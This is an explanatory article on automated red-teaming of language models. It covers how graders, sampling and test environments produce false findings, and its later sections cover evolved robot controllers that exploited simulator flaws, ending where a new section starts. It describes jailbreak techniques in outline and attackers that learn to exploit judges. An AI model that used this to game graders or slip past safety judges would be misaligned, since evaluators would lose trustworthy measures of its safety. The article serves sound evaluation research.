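# Automated red-teaming that exploits graders and test environments instead of finding real weaknesses

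## Automated red-teaming and how it produces false findings

Automated red-teaming uses a search or learning algorithm to find inputs that make an AI system misbehave. People also do this by hand, for instance by trying to talk a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, but a program can try thousands of inputs in the time a person needs for a few. Developers use the results to repair their models and to compare the safety of different models. The attempts produce too many answers for people to read, so a second program decides which attempts worked. If that program is wrong, or if the test differs from real use in an important way, the search can report a weakness that the system does not have.

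### The red-teaming loop

An *attacker* proposes an input, such as a request for a phishing email wrapped in a fictional story. The *target*, the system under test, responds inside a *test environment*. This environment is everything around the target during the test: the developer's standing instructions, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and, if the target can act, the files, tools and simulated users it meets. A *grader* scores the response, and the attacker uses the score to choose its next input.

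Attackers use the score in different ways. Best-of-N, one of the simplest, sends many slightly scrambled copies of a request and keeps the answer with the highest score. Other attackers are language models trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward. In a 2024 OpenAI paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues express this training as a formula. An attacker A turns a goal g into a prompt, the target M turns the prompt into a response, and a reward R scores the response. Training looks for the attacker that maximises the average of R(M(A(g))). Real harm affects the search only as far as R tracks it, and Beutel and colleagues warned that an attacker could succeed by finding weaknesses in the grader.

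A keyword grader checks each answer for a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. A *judge* is a trained model used as a grader, either a classifier or a language model with written scoring instructions.

### Success rates and error rates

Runs are usually summarised by the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts, or of tested behaviours, that the grader counts as successful attacks. The choice between the two can change the result greatly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on the same Llama 2 model, which scored 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring attack had drawn 392 answers to each request and submitted the highest-scoring one, while the other had drawn only one answer. A request that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at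 least once in 392, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the grader. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source scanner Garak against three models and compared Garak's own graders with a language-model judge on the same answers. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of the answers in six of those categories.

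To say how often a judge is wrong, one needs a reference verdict, such as that of a careful expert applying the stated criteria. Three quantities then describe the judge:

- *Sensitivity*, or the true positive rate, is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless answers that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful.

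Someone reading a red-teaming result has a flag in hand and wants to know whether to believe it, which is a question about precision. But precision is not a property of the judge alone. If p is the rate at which the target really fails, precision equals

p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

A judge's validation scores don't account for how often attacks on a given target really succeed, so the same judge can be trustworthy on a weak target and nearly useless on a strong one.

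### Where spurious findings come from

A *spurious finding* is an attempt scored as a success even though the target did not show the weakness being tested. This happens when the judge misclassifies a response, the test environment causes a failure that would not occur in real use, or the attempt achieves something other than its stated goal.

A grader can misread the target's answer. For example, a keyword grader can score a plain refusal as a success because the wording isn't on its list of refusal phrases, as in a case given by Erez and colleagues. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports another kind of misreading. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety training, and one known jailbreak is to ask in a language that the training barely covered. The researchers put 50 harmful requests to three small models in Scots Gaelic, Hmong,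 Zulu and Guarani and translated the answers back. A keyword grader counted 96% of the cases as successes, while a language-model judge with written criteria counted 2.7%. The researchers then read the 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently taking the task for a translation exercise, so the answer contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful help.

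Failures that the test environment creates are harder to spot because the judge may be right about what happened. Suppose a tester gives an AI agent a mock payment tool that lacks the real tool's confirmation step, and the agent sends money it should not have sent. The transfer is in the log, but the deployed system would have stopped it. The missing step is an *artifact*, a feature of the grader or test environment that has no counterpart in real use.

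Ordinary settings can also produce artifacts. One example is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each, at a very high temperature of 2.0. The judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. A failure seen only at 2.0 counts if users can set the temperature themselves, but not if the deployed product runs at a much lower fixed temperature, because no user will encounter that setting.

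Attacks can also score as successful without achieving their assigned goals. Beutel and colleagues trained one attacker with only a general content filter as its reward. The filter scored 96% of its attacks as successful, but the success rate was zero under graders written for the individual goals, which checked, for instance, whether an answer explained in detail how to embezzle money. The attacker had settled on nearly identical prompts that set off the filter whatever the goal was. The target's answers may well have been objectionable, but they were not evidence of the weaknesses the attacker was meant to find.

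Sometimes a red-teaming finding is false because the request was not harmful, so a model that answers it is not misbehaving. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of "harmful" requests and found that it included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be fine in two. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

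### Judge error and judge exploitation

A *judge error* is a wrong verdict, whatever the cause. Some errors are random. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that a judge with randomly sampled verdicts can flag a response on one call and pass it on the next. Other errors are systematic, as when a judge consistently mistakes fluent nonsense for instructions.

*Judge exploitation* occurs when a search selects or learns inputs because they produce wrong verdicts, whether or not anyone intends it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls this "judge hacking" and separates an implicit form from an explicit one. Best-of-N is its example of the implicit form. With up to 10,000 tries per request, it is likely to find an answer that the judge wrongly flags as harmful, and it keeps that answer. The explicit form occurs in attacks such as GCG-REINFORCE, which appends a string of word fragments to the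 request and uses the judge's scores to choose the fragments. Such a search can drift towards strings that produce misjudged answers instead of harmful ones. The paper stresses that neither method was meant to exploit a judge.

A single wrong verdict looks the same whether selection or learning led to it, but the distinction matters for predicting how many wrong verdicts a run will contain. Researchers usually measure a judge's error rate on a fixed collection of answers, and that rate holds for answers of that kind. Selection concentrates the errors among the results that the search reports. Learning also changes the answers themselves, so the error rate per attempt can climb during the run.

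### The arithmetic of many tries

Selection alone can make findings very unreliable, even with a judge that most people would call good. Suppose a target gives a truly harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. An attacker sends the request 1,000 times.

On any one try, the chance of a correct flag is 0.0001 × 0.9, or 0.00009. The chance of a false flag is 0.9999 × 0.005, or just under 0.005. Together they come to about 0.00509. If the tries are independent, then:

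- the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − 0.00509)^1000, about 99.4%;
- the chance of at least one truly harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999^1000, about 9.5%;
- the chance that a given flag is real is 0.00009 / 0.00509, about 1.8%.

The attacker will almost certainly report a success, and that success will almost certainly be false. A benchmark of 100 such requests would show an attack success rate of about 99%, even though only nine or ten of the requests had drawn a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the target never gives a harmful answer. If the attacker has 50 attempts at each request, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would still count about 39.5% of the requests as successful attacks.

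The result depends heavily on how often the target really fails. With the same judge and the same 1,000 tries:

| Truly harmful answers | Chance of at least one in 1,000 tries | Chance of at least one flag | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.7% | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 99.4% | 1.8% |

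So a judge can work well for years and then fail because the targets have improved. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, expresses the requirement as the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate. For half of all flags to be right, this ratio must be at least 99 when 1% of cases are real, and at least 9,999 when 1 in 10,000 are. The judge in the example has a ratio of 180. To meet the 1 in 10,000 requirement at the same sensitivity, its false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009%.

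Precision falls further if the attacker learns to exploit the judge. Suppose it finds a phrasing that doesn't change how often the target misbehaves, but draws harmless answers that the judge flags as harmful half the time. Precision then drops from 1.8% to about 0.02%, or one real finding in more than 5,000 flags.

In practice, tries are not fully independent. Answers to the same request resemble one another, so false flags tend to cluster on some requests, and any given request is less likely to get one than if tries were independent. Repeated verdicts on a single answer are not fully independent either. *The Great Pretender* proposes counting a jailbreak only if the judge flags it on all of several calls, and treats the answers that pass this test as genuinely harmful. If the judge's mistakes were random, a second flag on the same answer would raise precision in the example from 1.8% to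 about 76%. But if something in the text causes the mistake, the judge will repeat it, and the second flag will not improve precision.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues resembles the example. They sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model 100 times each, with no jailbreak. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, a trained classifier for 80% of them, and a language-model judge for 50%. When they read the answers themselves, which they describe as an informal check, they found successes for about 42%. Repeating the requests was enough to uncover real failures, but more than half of the successes counted by the keyword grader were spurious.

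### Selection on a noisy score

Many graders return a number instead of a yes or no, and the search keeps whatever scores highest. This leads to the problem often called Goodhart's law, in which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Evolved robot controllers that relied on flaws in their simulators were an early case. The score can be treated as the true value plus an error, so a candidate can reach the top because its true value is high, because its error happens to favor it, or both. How much of a winning score comes from error depends on how the errors are distributed.

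The mildest case is the one where true values and errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected true value of a candidate from its score. With both averages set to zero, it is

score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error).

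If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and half of the winning score is expected to be error. For example, if the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and the search picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, the winning score will average about 4.6 and the winner's true value about 2.3. The highest true value among the 1,000 would average about 3.2. The winner is still far better than a typical candidate, and a longer search would find a better one.

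That reassurance no longer holds when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail. They prove that as the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the candidates that pass falls back toward the average of all candidates, so in the limit the search selects only for error. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and true values have no upper limit, raising the threshold selects candidates of ever higher true value.

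In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score among the top candidates can go with a *lower* true value. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, even if score and true value have an overall correlation of 0.99.

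These theorems do not transfer directly to red-teaming. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer) and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also doubt that errors and true values are independent in practice. And a judge that scores from 0 to 1 cannot produce unlimited errors. But rare, large errors are enough to do similar damage. For example, if the true values are as before and the score is exactly right except for one candidate in 200, which gets 10 extra points, the variance of the error is only half that of the true values. Among 1,000 candidates, about five will get the extra points, and the winner will nearly always be one of them. Its score will be around 11 and its true value about 1, so about 90% of the score is error. The judge with a 0.5% false positive rate makes this kind of error, because it is nearly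 always right but completely wrong on one in 200 harmless answers.

Gao and colleagues also measured how selection affects a learned grader. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then used the smaller models' scores to pick the best answer from up to 60,000 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose at first and later fell. Independent normal noise cannot produce such a fall. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike anything in the small models' training data, for which the learned link between score and quality no longer holds. An attacker that searches for unusual inputs is likely to find ones that are similarly unlike the judge's training data.

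### What mistakes cost

Somebody has to investigate each false finding, and a developer who retrains a model to fix failures it does not have may only teach it to refuse harmless requests. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes a further problem known from other alarm systems, where people begin to ignore true alarms after enough false ones.

Judge errors can also distort comparisons between systems, even when the judge is equally accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both truly fail on half of the attempts and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge errs in a different direction on each system, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A buyer would pick the second system for a safety advantage it does not have. Rankings of attacks can go wrong in the same way. In one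 comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

These errors don't justify discarding flags. For *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 flagged answers from small open models. When only one of many sampled answers was flagged, the flag was right 54% of the time. Yet correcting for such errors barely changed the result for repeated sampling. The success rate of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 samples per prompt, fell from 65% to 62%, because most of the successful runs had produced several harmful answers. These models fail often, which puts them near the top of the table above, where most flags are real.

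Most flags near the bottom of the table are false, but the few real ones can matter a great deal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may behave safely in a small test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries will probably not occur in a test of 1,000, but it will occur about a hundred times in a million similar requests.

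## Evolved robots that exploited their simulators, and the remedy of noise, 1992 to 1997

Search programs found flaws in their own tests before language-model attackers did. In the early 1990s, roboticists began to evolve robot control programs in simulators, and some of the programs that scored best there were useless on real robots.

The field is called evolutionary robotics, and its method resembles animal breeding. A program creates a population of random controllers, usually small neural networks that turn sensor readings into motor commands. It tests each controller and scores it with a *fitness function*, such as the distance the robot covers in 20 seconds. High-scoring controllers become the parents of new ones, which combine their parents' settings with a few random changes. After hundreds or thousands of generations, the population usually contains controllers that score well. The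 fitness function corresponds to the grader in red-teaming, and the simulator corresponds to the test environment.

### Why the evolution took place in simulation

Testing every controller on the real robot would give the most trustworthy measure of fitness, but evolution needs a great many tests, and a real robot can't run faster than real time. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which Floreano and Mondada evolved collision-free driving on a small wheeled robot. Even this simple behaviour took 100 generations of 39 minutes each, or 65 hours. Someone also has to return the robot to its starting point, keep it powered and repair it. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2007), an overview of the field, adds that controllers from the early generations can damage the robot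 or injure bystanders. Most researchers therefore evolved controllers in a simulator and copied the best one onto the robot at the end.

In a 1992 paper, which Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey quote in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He wrote that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they seem to measure, and often return something else entirely. The physics of a moving robot is also very hard to simulate. The difference between how a solution performs in simulation and in the real world later became known as the *reality gap*.

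In the same year Husbands and Harvey, at the University of Sussex, advised designers to base the simulator on measurements from the real robot and to check it regularly. They also recommended adding noise, meaning random variation, to the simulated sensors and motors, and using neural networks that tolerate noise. They suggested that designers might even add more noise than the real robot has, because a controller that copes with this "envelope of noise" might also cope with inaccuracies in the simulator.

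### Solutions that worked only in the simulator

Brooks worried about ordinary inaccuracy in simulators. Selection makes this worse because it favours whatever scores highest, and sometimes the highest scores come from where the simulator is most wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of this.

One case comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. When he selected them for swimming, some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and this drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Sims's simulator calculated motion with Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The resulting error is small for slow movements but accumulates for fast ones. A textbook example, a mass bouncing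 on a spring, shows how strongly speed matters. With Euler's method, each step multiplies the energy of the mass by

1 + (ωh)²,

where ω is the rate of oscillation and h is the length of the step. If ωh is 0.01, the mass gains about 1% in energy over 100 steps. If the mass oscillates ten times as fast, its energy nearly triples over the same 100 steps. A creature that twitches fast enough gets free energy, and a fitness function that rewards speed will select it.

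Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar experience with simulated soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the collision. The program then pushed them out with an upward force. The energy from these corrections made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

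In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to it. Low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot earned a high score. Feldt expected a hard problem, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number representing it became too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to braking that would have destroyed the aircraft.

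Feldt became suspicious because the solutions came too easily, but an implausibly good result can also be real. Lehman and colleagues describe a test by Babak Hodjat in which evolution produced a set of logical rules that seemed far too small for its task. Hodjat's team assumed there was a bug and tried the rules on every possible input. The rules were correct on every input because they used the order in which the program evaluated them.

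These stories don't show how often simulators mislead a search, because Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. But researchers with long experience of simulators describe the problem as common. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, give the example of simulated robots that "explode", meaning their joints come apart and the main body flies off fast enough to earn high fitness.

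Sims, Cheney and Feldt could each find faulty code. But somebody has to notice a problem before they can repair it, and many differences between a simulator and the world are not bugs. For example, a simulated sensor that returns the same reading every time is a reasonable simplification, but a controller can come to depend on it.

### The 1995 experiment with three levels of noise

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the noise proposal on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. Eight infrared sensors around its body detect nearby objects and measure ambient light. They wrote equations for the robot's sensors and movement and fitted them to measurements from the real machine. They determined how much noise a realistic simulation should contain by measuring how much the robot's sensor readings and wheel speeds fluctuate.

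They set two tasks. In obstacle avoidance, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a square arena, 50 cm on each side, with four cardboard cylinders in it. The fitness was

V × (1 − √D),

where V is the sum of the wheel speeds over the trial and D is the size of the summed difference between the left and right wheel speeds, both scaled to a standard range. A robot scores well if it drives fast and its left and right turns roughly cancel. The formula has no term for collisions, because in a cluttered arena a robot has to avoid objects if it is to keep moving fast. In light seeking, the robot started at one end of a larger arena and had to reach a desk lamp at the other. Its fitness was 1 divided by the sum of its squared distances from the lamp at each time step.

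For each task, the researchers evolved controllers with no noise, noise at the measured level, and noise with twice the measured standard deviation. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, or 30 in all. Each run consisted of 1,000 fitness evaluations, each the average of two 20-second trials. The computer simulated these 11 or so hours of driving in an hour or less.

The researchers then copied the evolved controllers onto the real robot and gave each one two marks out of 10, one for how well it performed in repeated simulated tests and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

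| Task | Noise in the simulator | Match with reality, average (range) | Quality in simulation, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 6.2 (4 to 8) | 4.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As measured | 8.0 (7 to 9) | 6.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 6.8 (5 to 8) | 4.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 5.6 (4 to 8) | 6.4 |
| Light seeking | As measured | 7.8 (6 to 10) | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.4 (2 to 7) | 5.8 |

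Realistic noise gave the best match on both tasks. The evidence is thin, with five runs per row and subjective marks from the researchers, who could not think of a good objective measure. The ranges also overlap. Still, none of the ten controllers evolved with realistic noise scored below 6 for its match with reality, while six of the other 20 did.

The individual failures are more informative than the averages because Jakobi and colleagues could explain them. One obstacle avoider, evolved without noise, always turned through exactly ninety degrees. In the simulator it reacted identically to the same situation every time, so it could circle the room forever and score well. The real Khepera never responds exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it never settled into the circuit. It then ran into things because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

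A light seeker evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. Its network used one light sensor on each side of the body, each driving the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors caught little light, and the network sorted their readings into its lowest band, which produced no forward drive. In the simulator, the exaggerated noise regularly pushed both readings into a higher band at the same moment, so the robot moved forward and reached the lamp. The real sensors had too little noise for this, and the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The researchers gave it 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for its match with reality.

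This second failure complicated earlier advice about noise. Sofge and colleagues recount that Grefenstette and others had found too much noise in a simulator to be better than too little, because it encouraged more general solutions. Extra noise does make precise tricks such as the ninety-degree turn unworkable. But if the extra noise is present in every test, a controller can depend on it, even though the real world lacks it.

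Noise also affected the controllers' quality. Without it, evolution tended to produce "hit or miss" strategies that did very well from some starting positions and very badly from others. Each evaluation used only two random starts, so such a controller could get a high score by luck, a problem with selecting on any noisy score. Realistic noise made these strategies fail more often. Doubling the noise made scores depend on luck in a different way, since the same controller could get very different scores on two identical tests. The researchers thought it was probably a coincidence that the measured noise level produced both the best controllers and the closest match with reality.

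### Deciding what a controller may depend on

The 1995 approach required a carefully measured model of the whole robot, which is harder to build for more complex robots. Matarić and Cliff argued in 1996 that such simulators would eventually be so slow, or take so long to design, that one might as well use the real robot. Jakobi's 1997 paper starts from the observation that a simulator only has to be right about the things the controller uses.

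Jakobi also changed the definition of success. The 1995 experiment had compared the robot's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour in reality. He now counted a controller as having crossed the reality gap if it reliably did its task on the real robot, even if the robot moved quite differently from how it had in simulation.

The designer first chooses a *base set*, the real interactions between robot and environment that the simulator will model and that a controller may safely use. For a robot in a corridor, these could include how its infrared sensors respond to a wall and how its wheels respond to motor commands. Any other feature of the simulator that a controller could come to depend on is an *implementation aspect*, which has no basis in reality.

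Implementation aspects are hard to avoid because a program has to return some value even where its designer doesn't know the correct one. Suppose the designer knows that a certain sensor returns a number between 0 and 13 when it points at a dark wall, but doesn't know which number or how it changes. If the simulator always returns 7, a controller may evolve that works only when the reading is 7. The range of 0 to 13 belongs to the base set, while the choice of 7 is an implementation aspect.

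A controller is *base set exclusive* if it depends on the base set and nothing else. This would be enough if the simulator modelled the base set perfectly, which no simulator does. The controller must therefore also be *base set robust*, meaning that it still works when the real interactions differ somewhat from the modelled ones. Jakobi argued that a controller with both properties will work on the real robot, and he proposed a way to make evolution produce such controllers:

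1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and build a simulator that includes it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next, so widely that a controller which depends on any of them can't succeed consistently.
3. Vary the base set at random from one trial to the next as well, but only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

He called the idea behind this the *radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis*. It holds that a controller which succeeds consistently under such variation will also succeed in reality, however crude the simulator.

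### Variation between trials and success on every trial

Jakobi insisted that the simulator vary *between* trials. Adding noise during each trial is not enough, because a robot can evolve to rely on noise that is always present. The jittering light seeker had received random sensor readings at every moment, but the noise level was the same in every trial of every generation. If the level had varied between trials, the robot would have stalled in the quiet ones and lost fitness. Realistic noise still belongs in the simulator, but Jakobi treated it as part of the base set and held that its level should also vary a little between trials.

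Let F(c, b, m) be the score of controller c on a trial with base-set settings b and implementation settings m. The fitness is the average of F over n trials. If m is the same in every trial, this average cannot distinguish a controller that depends on that value from one that ignores it. If the program draws m afresh for each trial, a controller that works for only a fraction q of the possible values will succeed on a fraction q of the trials on average, and on all n trials with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.5 and n = 10, that probability is about one in a thousand.

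So the variation helps only if selection favours controllers that succeed on every trial, which Jakobi calls being "reliably fit". A search that scored each controller by its best trial would reward it for the one trial in which the random settings happened to suit it.

Two other experiments described by Lehman and colleagues illustrate these points, although neither involved a robot. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are food and which are poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The program always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last time. The order of presentation was an implementation aspect, and the researchers solved the problem by randomising it.

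Charles Ofria's experiment was harder to repair. Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate later rose anyway. The test used the same inputs each time, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment, which helped but did not end the problem. Programs evolved that randomly switched on and off the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed these tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing its single test, and could then copy itself faster in the main population. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its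 ancestors.

### The T-maze

Jakobi's first demonstration again used the Khepera, with a task that requires memory. The robot drives down a corridor and passes a lamp on its left or right. The corridor ends at a T-junction, where the robot must turn towards the side on which it saw the lamp.

The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. It modeled endless straight corridors instead of a T-maze. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in a T-maze the robot senses the same thing as in such a corridor, which is much easier to model. The simulated robot drove down one corridor for a set distance. The program then turned it ninety degrees and moved it to the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. The robot then had to go left or right.

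The main flaw in this arrangement was that the simulator put a solid wall behind a robot at the junction, where a real T-maze has the opening of the first corridor. Jakobi treated this wall as an implementation aspect. The sensors facing it returned their highest values in some trials, low values in others and random values in still others, so a controller had to ignore the wall to succeed consistently.

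At the start of each trial, the program also chose new values for the following features:

| Feature | Range | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the lamp | Left or right | Exclusive |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm | Exclusive |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | Exclusive |
| Length of the lit section | 2 to 12 cm | Exclusive |
| Robot's starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees either side of straight ahead | Exclusive |
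| Error added to wheel speeds | Up to 1 cm per second either way | Robust |
| Distance beyond which a sensor detects no wall | 7.1 to 10.1 | Robust |
| Distance below which a sensor gives its maximum reading | 4.1 to 6.1 | Robust |

The rows marked "exclusive" prevent a controller from depending on arbitrary features. For example, if the first corridor always had the same length, a controller could time its turn instead of sensing the junction. The rows marked "robust" prepare it for errors in the model. An error in the wheel speeds makes the robot curve when it should drive straight, so the controller has to keep correcting its course. The sensor distances are in the simulator's own adjusted units, roughly centimetres.

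A controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials, with points for distance travelled and a bonus of 100 for the correct turn. A controller that ignored the lamp and always turned left would earn the bonus in about half of its trials, and would get all ten turns right by luck once in 1,024 evaluations. A run produced about 100,000 new controllers, so if all of them had ignored the lamp, about a hundred would have got all ten turns right. Jakobi retested both parents each time they produced offspring, so a lucky score had little time to affect selection.

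Consistently successful controllers usually appeared within about 1,000 generations. Including the retests, that would take 45 million seconds of driving, or 17 months, on a real robot, but a computer simulated it in about four hours.

Jakobi then put one typical controller on the real Khepera and ran it 60 times, with the lamp on each side equally often. The corridors were 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and the narrowest was outside the range used in evolution. The robot turned the right way in all 60 trials. If the trials were independent, this result rules out a failure rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. This test doesn't show how much the variation contributed to the success, because Jakobi did not report a comparison with controllers evolved in the same simulator without it.

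### The gantry robot

The second demonstration came closer to such a comparison, because other controllers had already failed at the task. The Sussex gantry robot was a camera that hung from a frame and moved as if mounted on a small wheeled robot. In an arena with black walls, it had to find a white triangle and avoid a white square.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had evolved controllers for this task in 1994 on the real machine, without a simulator. The evolution took about 36 hours. The controllers succeeded about 80% of the time under favourable lighting, but failed if someone opened the blinds. The laboratory then hung up lamps, known locally as the "disco lights", that switched on and off at different rates, and the controllers failed completely under them.

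Evolution on real hardware had avoided the reality gap, but the solutions depended on the conditions in one room. Lehman and colleagues describe a more extreme example, in which Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a physical chip. The circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and used manufacturing quirks of that chip. Tests on a real system can also have artifacts if the system always runs under the same conditions.

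Jakobi set out to evolve a controller that would work under the disco lights. His base set consisted of how the robot moves and how bright the walls look to the camera. He did not model the lamps. On a scale from 0 to 15, a camera pixel that pointed at the triangle or square nearly always read 14 or 15, and one that pointed at a black wall read from 0 to 13. Pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling could return any value.

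The exact value within each range was an implementation aspect, and Jakobi varied both the value and the rule that produced it. At the start of each trial, the program picked one of three rules: the values changed randomly over time, changed as the robot turned, or stayed constant. If he had used only the first rule, the walls would have flickered in every trial, and robots could have evolved to rely on the flicker, much as they could with the surplus noise of 1995. To cover errors in the model, he also varied the camera's angle, the positions of the shapes' corners and the robot's momentum.

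Evolution took nearly 6,000 generations, which ran in 12 hours on a computer and would have taken three years on the real robot. Jakobi tested one of the evolved controllers 200 times under the disco lights. It reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. In three of the five failures, the robot didn't lock onto the triangle at first and ran out of time. In the fourth, Jakobi was polishing the rails and his body blocked the lights. He could not explain the fifth.

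The controller was far more reliable than those of 1994, but the simulator may not be the only reason. Jakobi first tried the same kind of neural network and evolutionary algorithm as the earlier study, so that he could compare the methods directly. He switched to a different design after repeated runs failed to produce a consistently successful controller. The real-world tests are strong evidence that the controller could handle changes in lighting, but weaker evidence that it could handle new starting positions, because they used the same four as the simulation.

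### Limits of the method

The method depends on the designer's list of implementation aspects. Jakobi called finding them the most difficult part of making them unreliable, because most arise by accident and can be subtle. If the designer overlooks one, it stays the same in every trial, and a controller that depends on it loses no fitness. Varying a feature may not help either, because all the variants may still have something in common. Jakobi's practical defence was that, with enough variation, it should be much easier for evolution to produce a controller that ignores the feature than one that finds the remaining regularity.

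But more variation also makes the task harder, and beyond some point no controller succeeds consistently, as happened with the older networks on the gantry task. That failure is easy to notice, unlike the false high score that too little variation produces. If the designer leaves too much out of the base set, the task can also become impossible, or a good real-world solution can be ruled out because it uses something the simulator treats as random.

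Jakobi described his 1997 guidelines as "not a step-by-step recipe", but a year later he published a seven-step guide in *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), together with an experiment on an eight-legged walking robot. The simulator was accurate only for successful walking. It was badly wrong about legs colliding or the belly dragging on the floor, but a controller that walks well never does either. Jakobi found that he did not need to add random variation to this model, because the fitness test already favoured behaviour that the simulator represented well, and the simulated sensors were too simple to contain anything misleading. He reported that the controllers worked on the real robot, but he had no measurements of its leg movements to show it. He also conceded that for many robots, a designer may not know in advance which parts of the physics successful behaviour will involve.

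Later researchers objected that Jakobi had given no general method for choosing what to vary and by how much. They argued that for legged robots, his technique required a lot of trial and error with the simulator, which is the kind of work that automatic search is supposed to save. More accurate simulators have not removed the need for such choices. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis wrote in 2017 that they had tried several physics simulators and met the reality gap with all of them, and that they did not expect any simulator to become both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to cross the gap easily. They used a few tests on the real robot to learn which simulated results could be trusted.

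## Robotics after 2000: measuring transfer to the real machine

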